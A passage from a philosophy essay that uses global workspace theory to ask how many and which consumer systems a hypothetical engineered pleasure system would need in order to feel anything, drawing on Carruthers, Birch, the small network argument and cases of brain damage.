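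This phrase could refer to a share of the modules or to an absolute number, and their own example counts against a share. Suppose the person starts with twenty modules that receive the broadcast, and the engineer adds 980 sensors that only send. If adding the first sensor cannot make her unconscious, it is hard to see how adding any later one could. Yet the share of her modules that receive the broadcast has fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent. Consciousness must then depend on how many modules receive the broadcast, or on which ones do, so it does not help Design C that its broadcast reaches every consumer it has, since it has only one.

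The thought experiment can't show how many receivers are enough, because it only adds modules to a system that already has plenty. Finding a minimum would require taking receivers away, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's intuitions weaken in those cases. They say their intuitions are also weaker about removing the workspace's control over attention or its ability to make contents coherent, and they allow that others might reasonably leave both off the list.

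They come closest to giving a number in an example of their own. They describe a language agent, a program that uses a language model to act on stored beliefs and plans, with three modules around a central workspace. One handles perception, one beliefs, and one desires and plans. The workspace broadcasts only to the last two, so the perception module only sends. They conclude that this agent would be phenomenally conscious if the theory is correct. So in their view, two receivers can be enough in a system that meets the other conditions.

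This favors Design D, at least in number, since it has three receivers. But the agent's two receiving modules do much more than Design D's consumers. The belief module rates the importance of each belief and draws new conclusions from the beliefs it holds, and the other module does something similar with desires. A skeptic could reasonably say that the example is persuasive mostly because of what the modules can do, rather than how many there are.

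### A hundred identical consumers

If only the number of modules and consumers mattered, a designer could easily meet any requirement by copying. Suppose she replaces the one consumer in Design C with a hundred copies of the same evaluation system, all of which give the pleasantness the same rating. The signal now has a hundred consumers, but the whole system can still do only one thing with it.

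Workspace theorists nearly always describe the benefit of broadcast in terms of variety. The 1998 paper, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote it, holds that once people are conscious of something they can perform "a large variety of operations on it". *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes a summary by Dehaene and Naccache in which the workspace makes information available to "a variety of processes". Dehaene and Naccache (2001) say that the workspace lets modules access each other's contents when they do not normally exchange information. A hundred identical evaluators would gain nothing from this, because none has information that the others lack.

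Simple arithmetic also suggests that a workspace is of little use in a system with few or identical modules. Butlin and colleagues contrast a workspace with connecting modules in pairs, which takes more and more resources as a system grows. Linking *n* modules in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, while linking each of them to a central hub takes *n*. Ten modules need 45 connections in pairs but 10 with a hub, four need 6 or 4, and three need 3 either way, so a hub saves connections only when there are at least four modules.

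Design D has four modules if one counts the unit that produces the pleasantness. But the calculation assumes that every module has something to send to every other, and in Design D only the pleasantness unit sends anything. Three wires from that unit to the consumers would be enough, with no hub. Likewise, a hundred wires would be enough for the hundred evaluators. One reason to think that a mind needs a workspace is that it saves wire. That reason doesn't apply to these designs, though saving wire is not the same as having experiences.

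Baars's feedback requirement also favors a variety of consumers. If receivers keep a content in the workspace only while they can still learn from it, a hundred identical evaluators would all finish learning from the pleasantness signal, and stop supporting it, at the same moment. Consumers that used the signal in different ways would finish at different times.

Some direct evidence also suggests that evaluation alone is not enough. Dehaene and Naccache describe a 1998 experiment by Whalen and colleagues in which people looked at neutral faces while the researchers briefly presented other faces, masked so that nobody consciously saw them. The amygdala, a structure involved in processing emotion, responded more strongly to masked fearful faces than to masked neutral ones. Dehaene and Naccache attribute such effects to dedicated pathways that assign emotional value to faces without involving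 the workspace. So a system can apparently evaluate something emotional without the person being aware of it, and it is hard to see how a hundred copies of that system would change this. The experiment does not settle the matter for Design C, because it concerned fear and the participants could not have reported a feeling that never reached the workspace.

Copies need not keep doing the same thing, however. If each of the hundred units learned from a different history, one might come to compare the pleasantness with yesterday's and another to predict when it will end. They would then be as varied as any other consumers, even though they started from a single design, because what matters is how differently they use the pleasantness.

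Like quantity, variety doesn't give a specific number, because the count depends on how finely one divides the systems. The 1998 diagram has five boxes. Changeux and Dehaene put autobiographical memory and the sense of self inside the box for long-term memory, but someone else might count these as two or three separate kinds. A finer division would produce dozens of kinds, and Design D's three consumers would look like a much smaller part of the whole.

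Changeux and Dehaene come closest to giving a lower limit when they discuss animals. They attribute a "minimal consciousness" to rats and mice, which sleep and wake, move about spontaneously, form representations of what they see and hear, store these in long-term memory, and use them to decide what to approach and avoid. Even this lowest level involves perception, memory, evaluation and movement. Design D has two of these four, plus attention. But Changeux and Dehaene call their classification "arbitrary and simplistic" and treat its levels as landmarks on a continuum, so reading it as a list of requirements would be a mistake.

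### People who have lost consumer systems

Brain damage sometimes removes a consumer system from a person who was certainly conscious before. Severe aphasia, a loss of language, takes away much of a person's ability to give verbal reports. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man, S.A., who could no longer build sentences or reliably understand them. He could still solve problems about cause and effect and work out what another person would falsely believe. Workspace theorists would expect this, since speech is only one of the systems that can use a conscious content, and his memory, planning and evaluation still worked.

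The best-known case of dense amnesia is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation and keep a number in mind as long as he rehearsed it. In 1968 Brenda Milner and colleagues reported his remark that every day was alone in itself, whatever enjoyment or sorrow he had had. He evidently thought he had enjoyed things he could not remember.

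Molaison's case suggests that pleasure does not need a consumer that stores it for later, though he kept many memories from before the operation and the short-term memory that lets a person follow a conversation. In their commentary on Claude, Dehaene and Naccache cite its lack of a body and of lasting memory for events as reasons for caution in comparing it with a human mind. But nobody took Molaison's amnesia as a reason to doubt that he was conscious, so a lack of new memories can't be decisive by itself.

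People with akinetic mutism are awake and may follow others with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak, although they are not paralyzed. The cause is often damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen (1983) described a woman who developed the condition after a stroke and later recovered. She said she had been able to follow conversations but had not talked because she had nothing to say, and her mind had been "empty". Her account suggests that experience can continue when a person does almost nothing with it. She also said that nothing had mattered to her, so her account gives little reason to think that pleasure can continue too.

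Changeux and Dehaene describe a related condition, auto-activation deficit. Patients stay in the same place all day, show no spontaneous activity and have an empty mind for hours, but they can perform complex activities when prompted. The usual cause is damage to the striatum and pallidum, deep in the brain, together with reduced activity in the frontal lobes. The patients' consumer systems still work, so the damage must have affected whatever normally activates them or supplies them with contents. Changeux and Dehaene take the condition as a sign that reward and the content of consciousness are closely linked.

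Even if a person can remain conscious without any one of language, new memories or initiative, it doesn't follow that a designer could leave out all three. Every patient described here lost one or two systems and kept many others, and no study has examined a conscious person with a single consumer.

Brain damage also rarely follows the theory's boundaries between workspace and consumers. According to Changeux and Dehaene, frontal lobe dementia selectively destroys neurons with long axons in the prefrontal cortex, the cells that the theory identifies with the workspace. Patients become apathetic and lose empathy, but these symptoms don't show how many consumers an intact workspace needs.

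There is also less evidence as the damage increases. Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient could describe her empty mind only because she later regained her speech and could remember the weeks without it. The closest human counterpart to Design C would be a patient who had lost speech, lasting memory and initiative. Even if she later recovered her speech, she could not tell anyone whether that period had been pleasant, because she would not remember it.

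## Whether there is a fact about partial workspaces

Birch imagines a healthy human workspace and disables its consumer systems one at a time. The person first loses either verbal report or the ability to work out what other people are thinking, and then both. The question is how much of the network could disappear before the rest was no longer enough for experience. Birch doesn't want to say that any broadcast network is enough, because then very simple robots would be conscious. He also sees no reason to require every consumer that humans have, since these include systems for language, social norms and social life.

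Studying animals and patients with fewer consumer systems can show which consumers matter only if researchers already know which of these subjects are conscious, and that is what they wanted to use the theory to determine.

Birch sees a wider dilemma here. There is good evidence that the full human workspace is enough for experience, because people who have it can report what they experience, but no other animal has it. A weaker condition would cover more creatures, but the evidence for it has to come from creatures that cannot report anything.

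His example of a weak condition comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who holds that midbrain structures are enough for experience, even without a cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein used this theory to argue that insects are conscious, because part of the insect brain has a similar function. Merker's evidence includes children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed many of their carers and analyzed thousands of carers' emails, which described children who turned towards things and seemed to recognize their siblings. Critics reply that these children have some cortex left, which might explain the behavior. Another difficulty is blindsight, in which people with an intact midbrain but a damaged primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there better than chance.

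A condition that Design C could meet would be even weaker, because Merker's midbrain combines information from several senses and directs the body towards objects, while Design C only passes one signal to one consumer.

### Carruthers's argument

Birch's dilemma is about what we can know. Carruthers argues that for many creatures there is nothing to know. He has changed his mind since he required a faculty of higher-order thought. In his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* he adopts global workspace theory because, as Jonathan Simon explains in his review of the book, he finds it simpler than his old theory and equally able to explain what needs explaining. Carruthers now identifies phenomenal consciousness with globally broadcast nonconceptual content, meaning perceptual detail finer than a person's concepts, such as the exact brown of a cup of coffee. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*,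 a post that summarizes part of the book, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Phenomenal consciousness is globally broadcast content of this kind and nothing more.
2. It is all-or-nothing, so a state cannot be partly phenomenally conscious.
3. The workspaces of other species resemble the human one to varying degrees and in different respects.
4. Nothing in the concepts people use to think about their own experiences fixes how much resemblance is enough.

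He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious.

The second premise allows that experiences can be faint. A patient going under an anesthetic may hear only a mumble of voices, but there is still definitely something it is like to hear it. In another review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Matthias Michel (2021) explains that Carruthers thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing, like being a triangle and unlike being bald, since a man can be kind of bald. This causes no trouble in humans, because Carruthers thinks entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing too.

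However, the consumers vary between species. One animal may plan well but have no language, and another may remember a great deal but reflect on nothing, so there is no single scale on which to rank them. Black (2020) explains in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness* that someone who cares most about access to higher-order thought will draw the line in a different place from someone who cares most about decision-making or short-term memory. Carruthers holds that there is no fact about whose weighting is right.

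The fourth premise depends on how Carruthers thinks people refer to their experiences. When the coffee drinker thinks "I like *this* feeling", she picks out a state in herself without describing how it works. Her thought does not include a rule for applying "this" to minds built differently. Anyone could adopt a rule, such as requiring a workspace to have five consumers, but he says this would be "a stipulation, not a discovery".

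According to Simon, Carruthers considers the possibility that the concept picks out a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. The best candidate would be any system that gives a mind a center, letting its parts coordinate around one set of representations. Many animals would qualify. Carruthers rejects the proposal because having a center does not explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. He thinks they find it puzzling because they can reflect on their broadcast states and form thoughts about them.

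Another of his arguments does not rely on consciousness being all-or-nothing. In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he imagines someone moving to a new city who says of one neighborhood, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" She could not list the features that prompted her remark, but we can settle whether another neighborhood is of the same sort by asking what she would judge if she visited it. Suppose she then asks whether a monkey has states like *this*, meaning her own experiences. The equivalent test would put her dispositions to judge into the monkey's mind. But a mind that can make such judgments is no longer a monkey's mind, so the test has no result for the monkey as it is.

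### Applying the argument to Designs C and D

Carruthers extends his conclusion to infants and some brain-damaged adults, but he does not discuss engineered pleasure, so what follows is an extension of his argument. A reader of his post came close to asking about Design C by wondering whether exactly one consumer would be enough for consciousness. Carruthers replied that there is no fact of the matter when the set of consumers differs from that of mature humans.

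By this standard there is no fact about whether Design D feels anything either. Its three consumers resemble the human set more closely than one does, but none of them can form the thought "this feels good". Design E adds competition, which does not enable it to form that thought. On Carruthers's view, a designer could keep adding consumers and each would make the system more like a human, but there would be no fact about whether it felt anything until it came close to having a human mind.

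The two arguments seem to give different results for Design A. Carruthers counts unbroadcast states in the human brain, such as the response to a masked picture, as clear cases of unconscious perception. Design A broadcasts nothing, so by the argument from resemblance we can conclude that it feels nothing. The neighborhood argument apparently does not support that conclusion. A single unit cannot judge its own states any more than a monkey can, so the test gives no result for either. Another reader made a similar complaint, asking why the lack of facts should stop at animals and not extend to plants, lakes and mountains. If a theory does not let us conclude that a lake feels nothing, it is not much use for choosing between designs, so the argument from resemblance is the better one to test.

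### Whether the argument proves too much

Black thinks the argument would also rule out facts about human consciousness. Young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities lack some of the consumer systems of a healthy adult. Healthy adults' abilities also vary within and across cultures. If no degree of resemblance is the right one, Black argues, each person can be sure only of their own consciousness, and there is no fact about whether anyone whose mind works differently is conscious.

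The part about healthy adults is not convincing. Black himself notes that Carruthers accepts that a mind is conscious if it counts as conscious whichever reasonable weighting of the similarities is used, and most adults probably resemble each other closely enough to meet this condition. They can also think about their own experiences, so the neighborhood test works for them. The part about children is harder to answer, and Carruthers accepts the consequence. When a reader pointed out that we regard patients with language loss or akinetic mutism as conscious, he replied that what we tend to think is irrelevant. His reply is consistent, but the woman who recovered from akinetic mutism and described her empty mind was reporting on a time when several of her consumers did almost nothing. If there was no fact about her experience then, it is unclear what she was remembering.

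Michel has a better version of the objection. Carruthers says there is no fact about whether a bee is conscious, although its tiny brain may broadcast signals on a small scale. But a human brain also contains many small-scale broadcasts, for example in the system that guides the hand towards a cup. If these are in fact unconscious, we should be able to say the same about the bee. If there is no fact about whether they are conscious, nobody can claim that processing outside the main human workspace is unconscious, and the whole case for global workspace theory rests on comparing conscious processing with unconscious processing.

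Carruthers could reply that people can examine themselves and find no experience of the signals that guide their fingers, whereas nobody can examine a bee's mind from the inside. But people would find no such experience even if the signals were conscious, because the signals do not reach the systems people use to examine themselves. Design C resembles the hand-guiding system more than it resembles a whole mind. If a signal serving one narrow purpose is definitely unconscious inside a human head, it is hard to see why its status should become indeterminate in a separate system.

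Michel also doubts that the theory has enough support to justify accepting such an uncomfortable conclusion. To make a stimulus invisible, experimenters usually weaken the signal it produces in the brain, so the difference between seeing and not seeing may partly reflect a difference in signal strength.

### A core mechanism and the specificity problem

*Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (Birch 2020) challenges the premise that workspaces only resemble each other more or less. Birch thinks it is a serious possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcast mechanism that many animals definitely share, however much their consumer systems differ. There would then be a fact about each animal that researchers could look for. The theory's main developers seem to expect something like this. Dehaene has written that he would not be surprised to find the same sort of workspace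 in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish.

It is uncertain whether such a core exists. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, the model needs important modifications before it fits the earliest-branching vertebrates. Michel doubts that anyone can identify the essential features of a workspace, or test for them in animals without already knowing which animals are conscious. Attention and working memory, the obvious candidates for these features, may come in degrees.

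The philosopher Henry Shevlin has named the underlying difficulty the specificity problem. One can describe the coffee drinker's workspace at several levels of detail:

- It makes contents available to many systems.
- It makes them available to memory, evaluation, planning, speech and attention.
- It makes them available to those systems by means of long-range neurons in the cortex.

All three descriptions fit every healthy adult, so studying healthy adults will not show which one states the condition for consciousness. Design E might satisfy the top description if "many" is read generously, but it would fail the other two.

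Shevlin's own proposal builds on a suggestion by Birch. Birch suggests that researchers look for abilities that conscious perception of a stimulus seems to improve in people, then test whether the same abilities occur together in animals and disappear together when the stimulus is masked. This approach is promising for bees, but it would help little with Designs C and D, which have hardly any abilities to test and receive no stimuli to mask.

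Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also try to solve the specificity problem, by asking what a workspace is useful for and by imagining changes to a conscious system. Nicholas Shea has another approach, which Birch (2022) discusses in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. People use the concept of consciousness to make predictions that usually come true. For example, someone who consciously sees a thing will probably remember it later, and someone who has seen colors can probably imagine them. Shea proposes that the concept refers to whatever property makes such predictions succeed. Birch thinks this may help us choose between coarse and fine descriptions of the workspace, since the right one would contain just enough detail to explain the links to memory and imagination. Designs C and D might well fail that standard, because neither can imagine anything.

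Simon's reply is similar. According to reference magnetism, words and concepts tend to refer to the most natural nearby category, even if no one who uses them has it in mind. If the coffee drinker's "this" works the same way, it may refer to one particular mechanism, and there would be a fact about every creature, though we might not know it. Carruthers's fourth premise would then establish only that her intentions do not settle the matter, and something else might.

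Even so, another kind of indeterminacy would remain, which Birch takes from the philosopher David Papineau. In humans, the workspace function always occurs together with the neurons that carry it out. If consciousness is a physical property that people pick out only by having it, their concept of it may refer to the function or to the neural mechanism, and Papineau argues that no fact determines which. Birch doubts that Shea's approach helps here, because both properties explain the successful predictions equally well. A bird or a machine may have the function without the mechanism. For hedonium, this indeterminacy is wider than the one Carruthers describes, because it would affect every design made of something other than mammalian neurons, including an artificial system with all the consumers a human has.

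Black reaches a determinate answer by a different route. He argues that people can learn something about the function of experience just by reflecting on it. Their experience gives them a constantly updated, unified map of themselves in their surroundings, which their decision-making systems can use. The map binds color, shape and smell into single objects and links each moment to the recent past. He thinks such a map is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. If he is right, there is a fact about whether Designs C and D feel anything, and they don't, because neither represents any surroundings.

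This is a bold conclusion to draw from reflection, because simpler experience may be possible even if all human experience has this structure. Birch mentions the philosopher Andrew Lee's example of an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness, and the example does not seem incoherent. Anyone who finds Lee's animal possible will not accept that experience requires Black's map.

### Degrees of consciousness

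Carruthers's conclusion depends on his rejection of partial consciousness. Birch accuses him of a double standard. People find it intuitive that a state is either conscious or not, and equally intuitive that there is always a fact about which it is. Carruthers treats the first intuition as beyond challenge but gives up the second. Michel says that if he had to choose, he would rather give up the idea that consciousness has no degrees.

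Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, argues that Carruthers cannot consistently deny that consciousness comes in degrees, because he identifies consciousness with a kind of representational content, and representation comes in degrees. For example, the word "meat" once meant food in general and gradually came to mean flesh, so at some point there was no sharp answer about what it represented. Biological representations probably also evolved by small steps, as wings did.

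Carruthers has a reasonable answer, since he identifies consciousness with content that is broadcast, and vague content can still be definitely broadcast. But if it is unclear whether a state represents anything, it is also unclear whether there is any content to broadcast. The argument is therefore strongest against very simple systems such as Design C, where it may be indeterminate whether the unit represents pleasantness or is merely in a state that we have labeled that way.

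Barcellos also objects to the fourth premise. Carruthers relies on what people intend to refer to when they think about "this experience", but offers no evidence about those intentions. A dualist may mean a nonphysical quality, and someone who thinks the mind extends through the body may mean something bodily. Barcellos suggests that the absence of facts may be a product of Carruthers's theory of meaning. This weakens the case for the premise, but the specificity problem would remain under a different theory of meaning, because one would still have to say what picks out the right level of detail.

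The best-known workspace theorist to argue that consciousness comes in degrees was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared it to fame. On this view, Schwitzgebel explains, a content can influence some systems without being available to others, and there is no single workspace it must enter. Some visual illusions seem to work this way. People say that one of two same-sized objects looks smaller, but open their fingers equally wide when they reach for each. Skilled movement in sport also seems to combine a lot of information that players cannot fully report. Someone who thinks a content either enters the workspace or doesn't can reply that modules share some information unconsciously, or that people report their experiences incompletely.

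If Dennett is right, disabling consumer systems one by one makes a content gradually less famous, and no particular removal has to end the experience. But we then have to make sense of an experience that is only partly there, which is different from a faint one. A faint pleasure is fully felt but weak, and it is hard to say what a strong pleasure that is only partly felt would be like.

Degrees would also change the designer's calculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pleasantness signal uses one joule a second, each consumer uses another joule, and pleasure is proportional to the number of consumers. Design C would then give 1 unit of pleasure for 2 joules, or 0.5 per joule. Design D would give 3 for 4 joules, or 0.75, and a system with thirty consumers would give about 0.97, so removing consumers would reduce the pleasure per joule. But if one consumer were enough for 80 percent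 of the full pleasure and three were enough for all of it, Design C would give 0.4 units per joule and Design D only 0.25. Dennett's view does not specify how pleasure increases with the number of consumers, or whether memory counts for as much as evaluation, so Carruthers's question about weights arises again in a different form.

### Valuing pleasure without a fact

Carruthers does not think the lack of a fact matters. He says that once we know how an animal's mind works and how it resembles ours, we know everything there is to know about it, because there is no further property of feeling that it might have or lack. According to Simon, he adds that some reasonable accounts of morality do not depend on consciousness. For instance, one could care about whether animals get what they want, where wanting is a matter of how their minds work.

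This does not help someone who wants to fill the universe with pleasure. Simon notes that Carruthers does not argue against hedonic utilitarianism in the book, but says it implies that there will sometimes be no fact about whether a pain is bad. The same would apply to whether the pleasure in Design C is good. Shulman's H, the pleasure obtained per joule, would have no definite value for a galaxy full of Design C systems.

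The lack of a fact about whether Design C feels pleasure is different from not knowing whether it does. A hedonist who thought there was a 10 percent chance that it did could multiply the possible gain by 0.1 and compare the result with other projects. If there is no fact, the 10 percent is not a probability of anything. The hedonist can still decide to count the signal as pleasure, but no discovery about the system could show that decision to be right or wrong.

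Birch considers several rules for acting when it is indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. He wrote them for cases where animals might suffer, and they have uneven results for manufactured pleasure:

- One may treat the animal either way, provided that one stays consistent. A designer who counted the pleasantness in Design C would then also have to count a one-consumer pain system as suffering.
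- One must treat the animal as conscious wherever it might suffer. This is a reason not to build the pain system, but it gives no reason to build Design C.
- One must do the same, but the interests of definitely conscious beings always come first. Resources that could make people happy would not go to Design C.
- One must do the same, but the interests of definitely conscious beings count for more by some multiple.

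The last rule would often be enough to settle the matter. Suppose Design D would produce a hundred times as much pleasure per joule as a happy human life if we counted its signal as pleasure. The designer should build it if the rule favors definite cases by a multiple of ten, but not if the multiple is a thousand. Birch points out that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to choose the multiple.

Rules that favor definite cases are biased toward the beings who make them. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves reflective thought and forms a concept of consciousness by attending to its own states. It would be indeterminate whether this concept referred to the function of the birds' workspace or to the bird neurons that carry out that function. The birds could decide that it refers to the neurons, and conclude that mammals deserve no more consideration than similar beings that feel nothing.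 A hedonist who stipulates that only systems like the human brain feel pleasure is in the same position as those birds.

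## Very small workspaces

If there is a fact about whether each workspace makes its contents conscious, there is a fact about the smallest workspaces too. Anyone who accepts the ambitious reading therefore has to say whether a handful of connected units can feel anything. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raised this problem for theories of consciousness in general. Their argument has three premises:

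1. If a theory gives a sufficient condition for consciousness, every system that meets the condition is conscious.
2. For each current theory, a network of a few neurons meets the condition.
3. Those networks are not conscious.

It follows that none of the theories gives a sufficient condition. The first premise follows from the meaning of "sufficient", and Herzog and colleagues support the second with examples. If loops of activity are enough for experience, as Lamme holds, then two neurons that send signals to each other are conscious. Other theories tie consciousness to a winner-take-all process, in which several signals compete until only one remains active. Seven neurons can do this: three that compete, three that supply them with input, and one that controls vigilance, which is roughly how close a match must be for the network to accept it. If synchronized firing is sufficient, three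 neurons are enough.

Herzog and colleagues argue against requiring a conscious system to have a great many neurons. They describe a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbors, and see no obvious reason why it should be any better at producing consciousness than a chain of three.

A more careful reply is that the connections must be complex. One proposal requires a cluster of neurons that has only weak links to the neurons around it and can be in many different states. Herzog and colleagues construct a nine-neuron network that meets this requirement, made of three groups of three with weak links between the groups. Each neuron has 2^*p* possible states, labelled by *p* binary digits. The three neurons in a group settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds and each later digit in half the time of the one before. The total is 200 × (1 −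 1/2^*p*) milliseconds, so three neurons can agree on one of arbitrarily many states in under 200 milliseconds. No real neuron is this precise, but the example shows that having many possible states does not by itself require a large network.

They mostly assume the third premise, expecting that readers will not want to call these networks conscious, but they also argue that calling them conscious causes serious problems once small networks are joined together. They mention workspace models only in passing, when they discuss a theory of perception that borrows attention and planning from such a model. They reply that attention needs only one extra input from a second group of neurons.

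### A workspace of five units

Herzog later applied the argument to the workspace directly. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, set four tests for theories and applied them to thirteen. They think global workspace theory does well on three:

- It explains cases in which people consciously see a stimulus on some trials and miss it on others.
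- It does not tie consciousness to one kind of wiring, which no experiment on behavior could confirm, because a network with different wiring can produce the same behavior.
- It gives an answer for systems other than humans, since it counts any system with a workspace as conscious.

Global workspace theory fails the test posed by the small network argument. According to Doerig and colleagues, two peripheral neurons connected to a small workspace with internal loops would meet the theory's criteria, but workspace theorists do not usually accept that such a network is conscious.

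Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a slightly larger system, with five neurons, as an objection to their own view. A designer could turn it into a pleasure system by changing what the neurons respond to.

| Unit | Role in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's system | Role in a pleasure system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensory neuron that responds to one kind of input | Produces the pleasantness signal |
| 2 | Sensory neuron that responds to another kind of input | Reports the system's temperature |
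| 3 | Workspace neuron that controls ignition | Admits one of the two signals |
| 4 | Workspace neuron that processes the admitted content and broadcasts it | Holds the admitted signal and sends it to units 1, 2 and 5 |
| 5 | Neuron that moves a robotic limb | Keeps the power on while the signal is pleasant |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the pleasantness signal has a strength of 8 and the temperature signal a strength of 5. Unit 3 admits the stronger signal, pleasantness. Unit 4 then fires at a rate that represents pleasantness, and in response unit 5 keeps the power on. Unit 4 also feeds back to the first two units, strengthening the pleasantness signal and weakening the temperature signal. If the system overheats and the temperature signal rises to 12, it replaces pleasantness in the workspace, and unit 5 cuts the power.

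The broadcast reaches all three of this system's modules (units 1, 2 and 5), so the system meets the broadcast condition set by VanRullen and Kanai and by Butlin and colleagues. It does worst on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's requirement that the workspace manipulate its contents and make them more coherent, because one neuron can do little of either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that the system might come close to meeting their conditions, but they think a few more neurons might be enough to meet them fully. They also find it implausible that a system with so few neurons could be conscious.

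Design D can be just as small, because each of its consumers could be a single unit, even though they sound like mental faculties. Suppose a workspace unit receives a pleasantness of 8 and sends it to the memory, evaluation and attention units. The memory unit holds a running average of 6 and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new value, so it now holds 6.2. The evaluation unit subtracts the earlier average from the present value and gets 2. The attention unit amplifies the pleasantness whenever the evaluation is positive. Each consumer uses the signal in its own way, yet the whole design has only five units, counting the source of the pleasantness, so it feels nothing if being that small rules out feeling.

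In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel writes that if the simplest version of the theory is correct, "we can easily create a conscious machine". He considers whether workspace theorists might mean only "accessible in a global workspace" by "conscious". Such a machine would then be easy to build, but it would not necessarily feel anything.

Programmers have built simple workspaces. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a 1999 program that scheduled university seminars by reading and writing messages. They think such programs are more vulnerable to the small network argument than the language agents they defend, because the programs can do very little and would need a major redesign to do much more.

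### Accepting that tiny systems feel something

One can avoid the conclusion by denying the third premise. Lamme attributes a very faint consciousness to small networks, and supporters of integrated information theory accept that two neurons connected in both directions are conscious. A workspace theorist could likewise accept that the five-unit system is conscious. Designs D and E would then feel pleasure, while Design A would still feel nothing because it has no receivers.

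No evidence could confirm whether a very small workspace feels anything. Doerig and colleagues point out that researchers can compare conscious and unconscious processing in people but have no such comparisons for small networks, so any line between the tiny systems that feel something and those that don't would be arbitrary. Albantakis similarly holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it.

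If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a brain with more than ten billion may contain billions of conscious subsystems. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system and the vegetative nervous system, which regulates the internal organs, also seem to have the structure of a workspace that broadcasts. A theorist who accepts that the five-unit system is conscious must either accept that all of these are too or explain why they are different. Michel's point about the system that guides a hand towards a cup also applies here, because the evidence for the theory depends on such small broadcasts being unconscious.

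One could say that a workspace counts only if it is not part of a larger one. Integrated information theory has a similar rule, which attributes consciousness only to the subsystem that integrates the most information. The hand-guiding system would then be unconscious because it sits inside a person, while an isolated five-unit system would be conscious. But suppose an engineer makes the five-unit system a module of a large workspace that is busy with something else, using a line that only sends signals from the module to the workspace. Under this rule, the five-unit system's pleasure would end even though nothing inside it had changed. This is as hard to believe as the idea that disabling an idle consumer could end an experience.

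Combining systems also makes pleasure hard to count. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each. The result might be one consciousness, two, or several new ones belonging to new coalitions of neurons. A designer who connected a million pleasure systems would not know whether she had made a million pleasures, one, or some number in between.

### Adding a further condition

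Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sympathize with the third premise. They think people who find it compelling suspect that consciousness has a further necessary condition, which they call X, that small systems lack. They ask that any proposed X be intuitively plausible and supported by the science of consciousness. The four candidates they consider are the ability to represent things, the ability to think, agency, and having a point of view. The table below applies these four conditions to Design D, along with self-monitoring, which Dehaene and Naccache require of a conscious machine in their 2026 commentary on Claude.

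| Added condition | Does Design D meet it? | A small addition that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Only if its signal really stands for pleasantness | None is obvious, since the problem is what the signal means |
| Thought | Only if comparing the present with an average counts as judging | A unit that predicts the next value |
| Agency | No, because it does not act on anything outside itself | A motor and a target |
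| Point of view | No, because it has no actions of its own to keep track of | A motor, a sensor and a unit that subtracts |
| Self-monitoring | No | A unit that estimates how reliable the memory is |

At least three of these conditions exclude Design D as it stands, but each seems to have a modest version that a few extra units could satisfy. The point of view is the clearest case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who builds on Merker's work. On this account, a system has a point of view if it systematically distinguishes the changes it causes from those that come from outside. Suppose Design D had a heater and a thermometer. If the heater should have raised the temperature by 3 degrees and the thermometer shows a rise of 5, an added unit could subtract the expected rise from the measured one to get the 2 degrees due to the surroundings.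 The system would then separate its own effects from other changes, but it would be no easier to believe that it feels anything.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it is not clear that a small model could plausibly think, be an agent or have a point of view "in the relevant sense". This is reasonable, but whether a small model could do so depends on what that sense is. Somebody who rejects the heater example because subtraction isn't a real point of view should explain what a real one requires.

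In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tests his intuitions with a simple computer puzzle game in which the player moves a character called the Hero to an exit. One enemy, a worm, moves one tile closer to the Hero at every step, so it has a goal of a kind, but he does not think it is conscious. He then imagines improving the Hero so that it plans its own route, has information only about objects in its line of sight, detects contact through sensors on its skin, moves away when touched, keeps a count of its health, and has a brain that receives the sensors' signals. None of these additions persuades him that the Hero is conscious, though he thinks the final version might satisfy several criteria that a biologist has used to argue that fish are conscious.

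Muehlhauser begins to worry only when the program becomes so complicated that he can no longer trace what it is doing, or when its workings seem to capture the details of his own experience. The second condition is a possible X, though he gives it little weight and does not describe such a program. It would exclude Design D, because the coffee drinker's experience contains far more than a number and its average. The first condition depends more on the observer than on the program, since someone else might be able to trace it.

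An added condition may also turn out to matter more than the workspace itself, as Doerig and colleagues point out. If a point of view is what separates conscious systems from unconscious ones, a system with a point of view but no workspace might also be conscious. Herzog and colleagues suggest that features such as loops and attention may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and the same could be true of a workspace. A designer of hedonium would then have to include both consumer systems and the added condition.

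### Requiring the full human architecture

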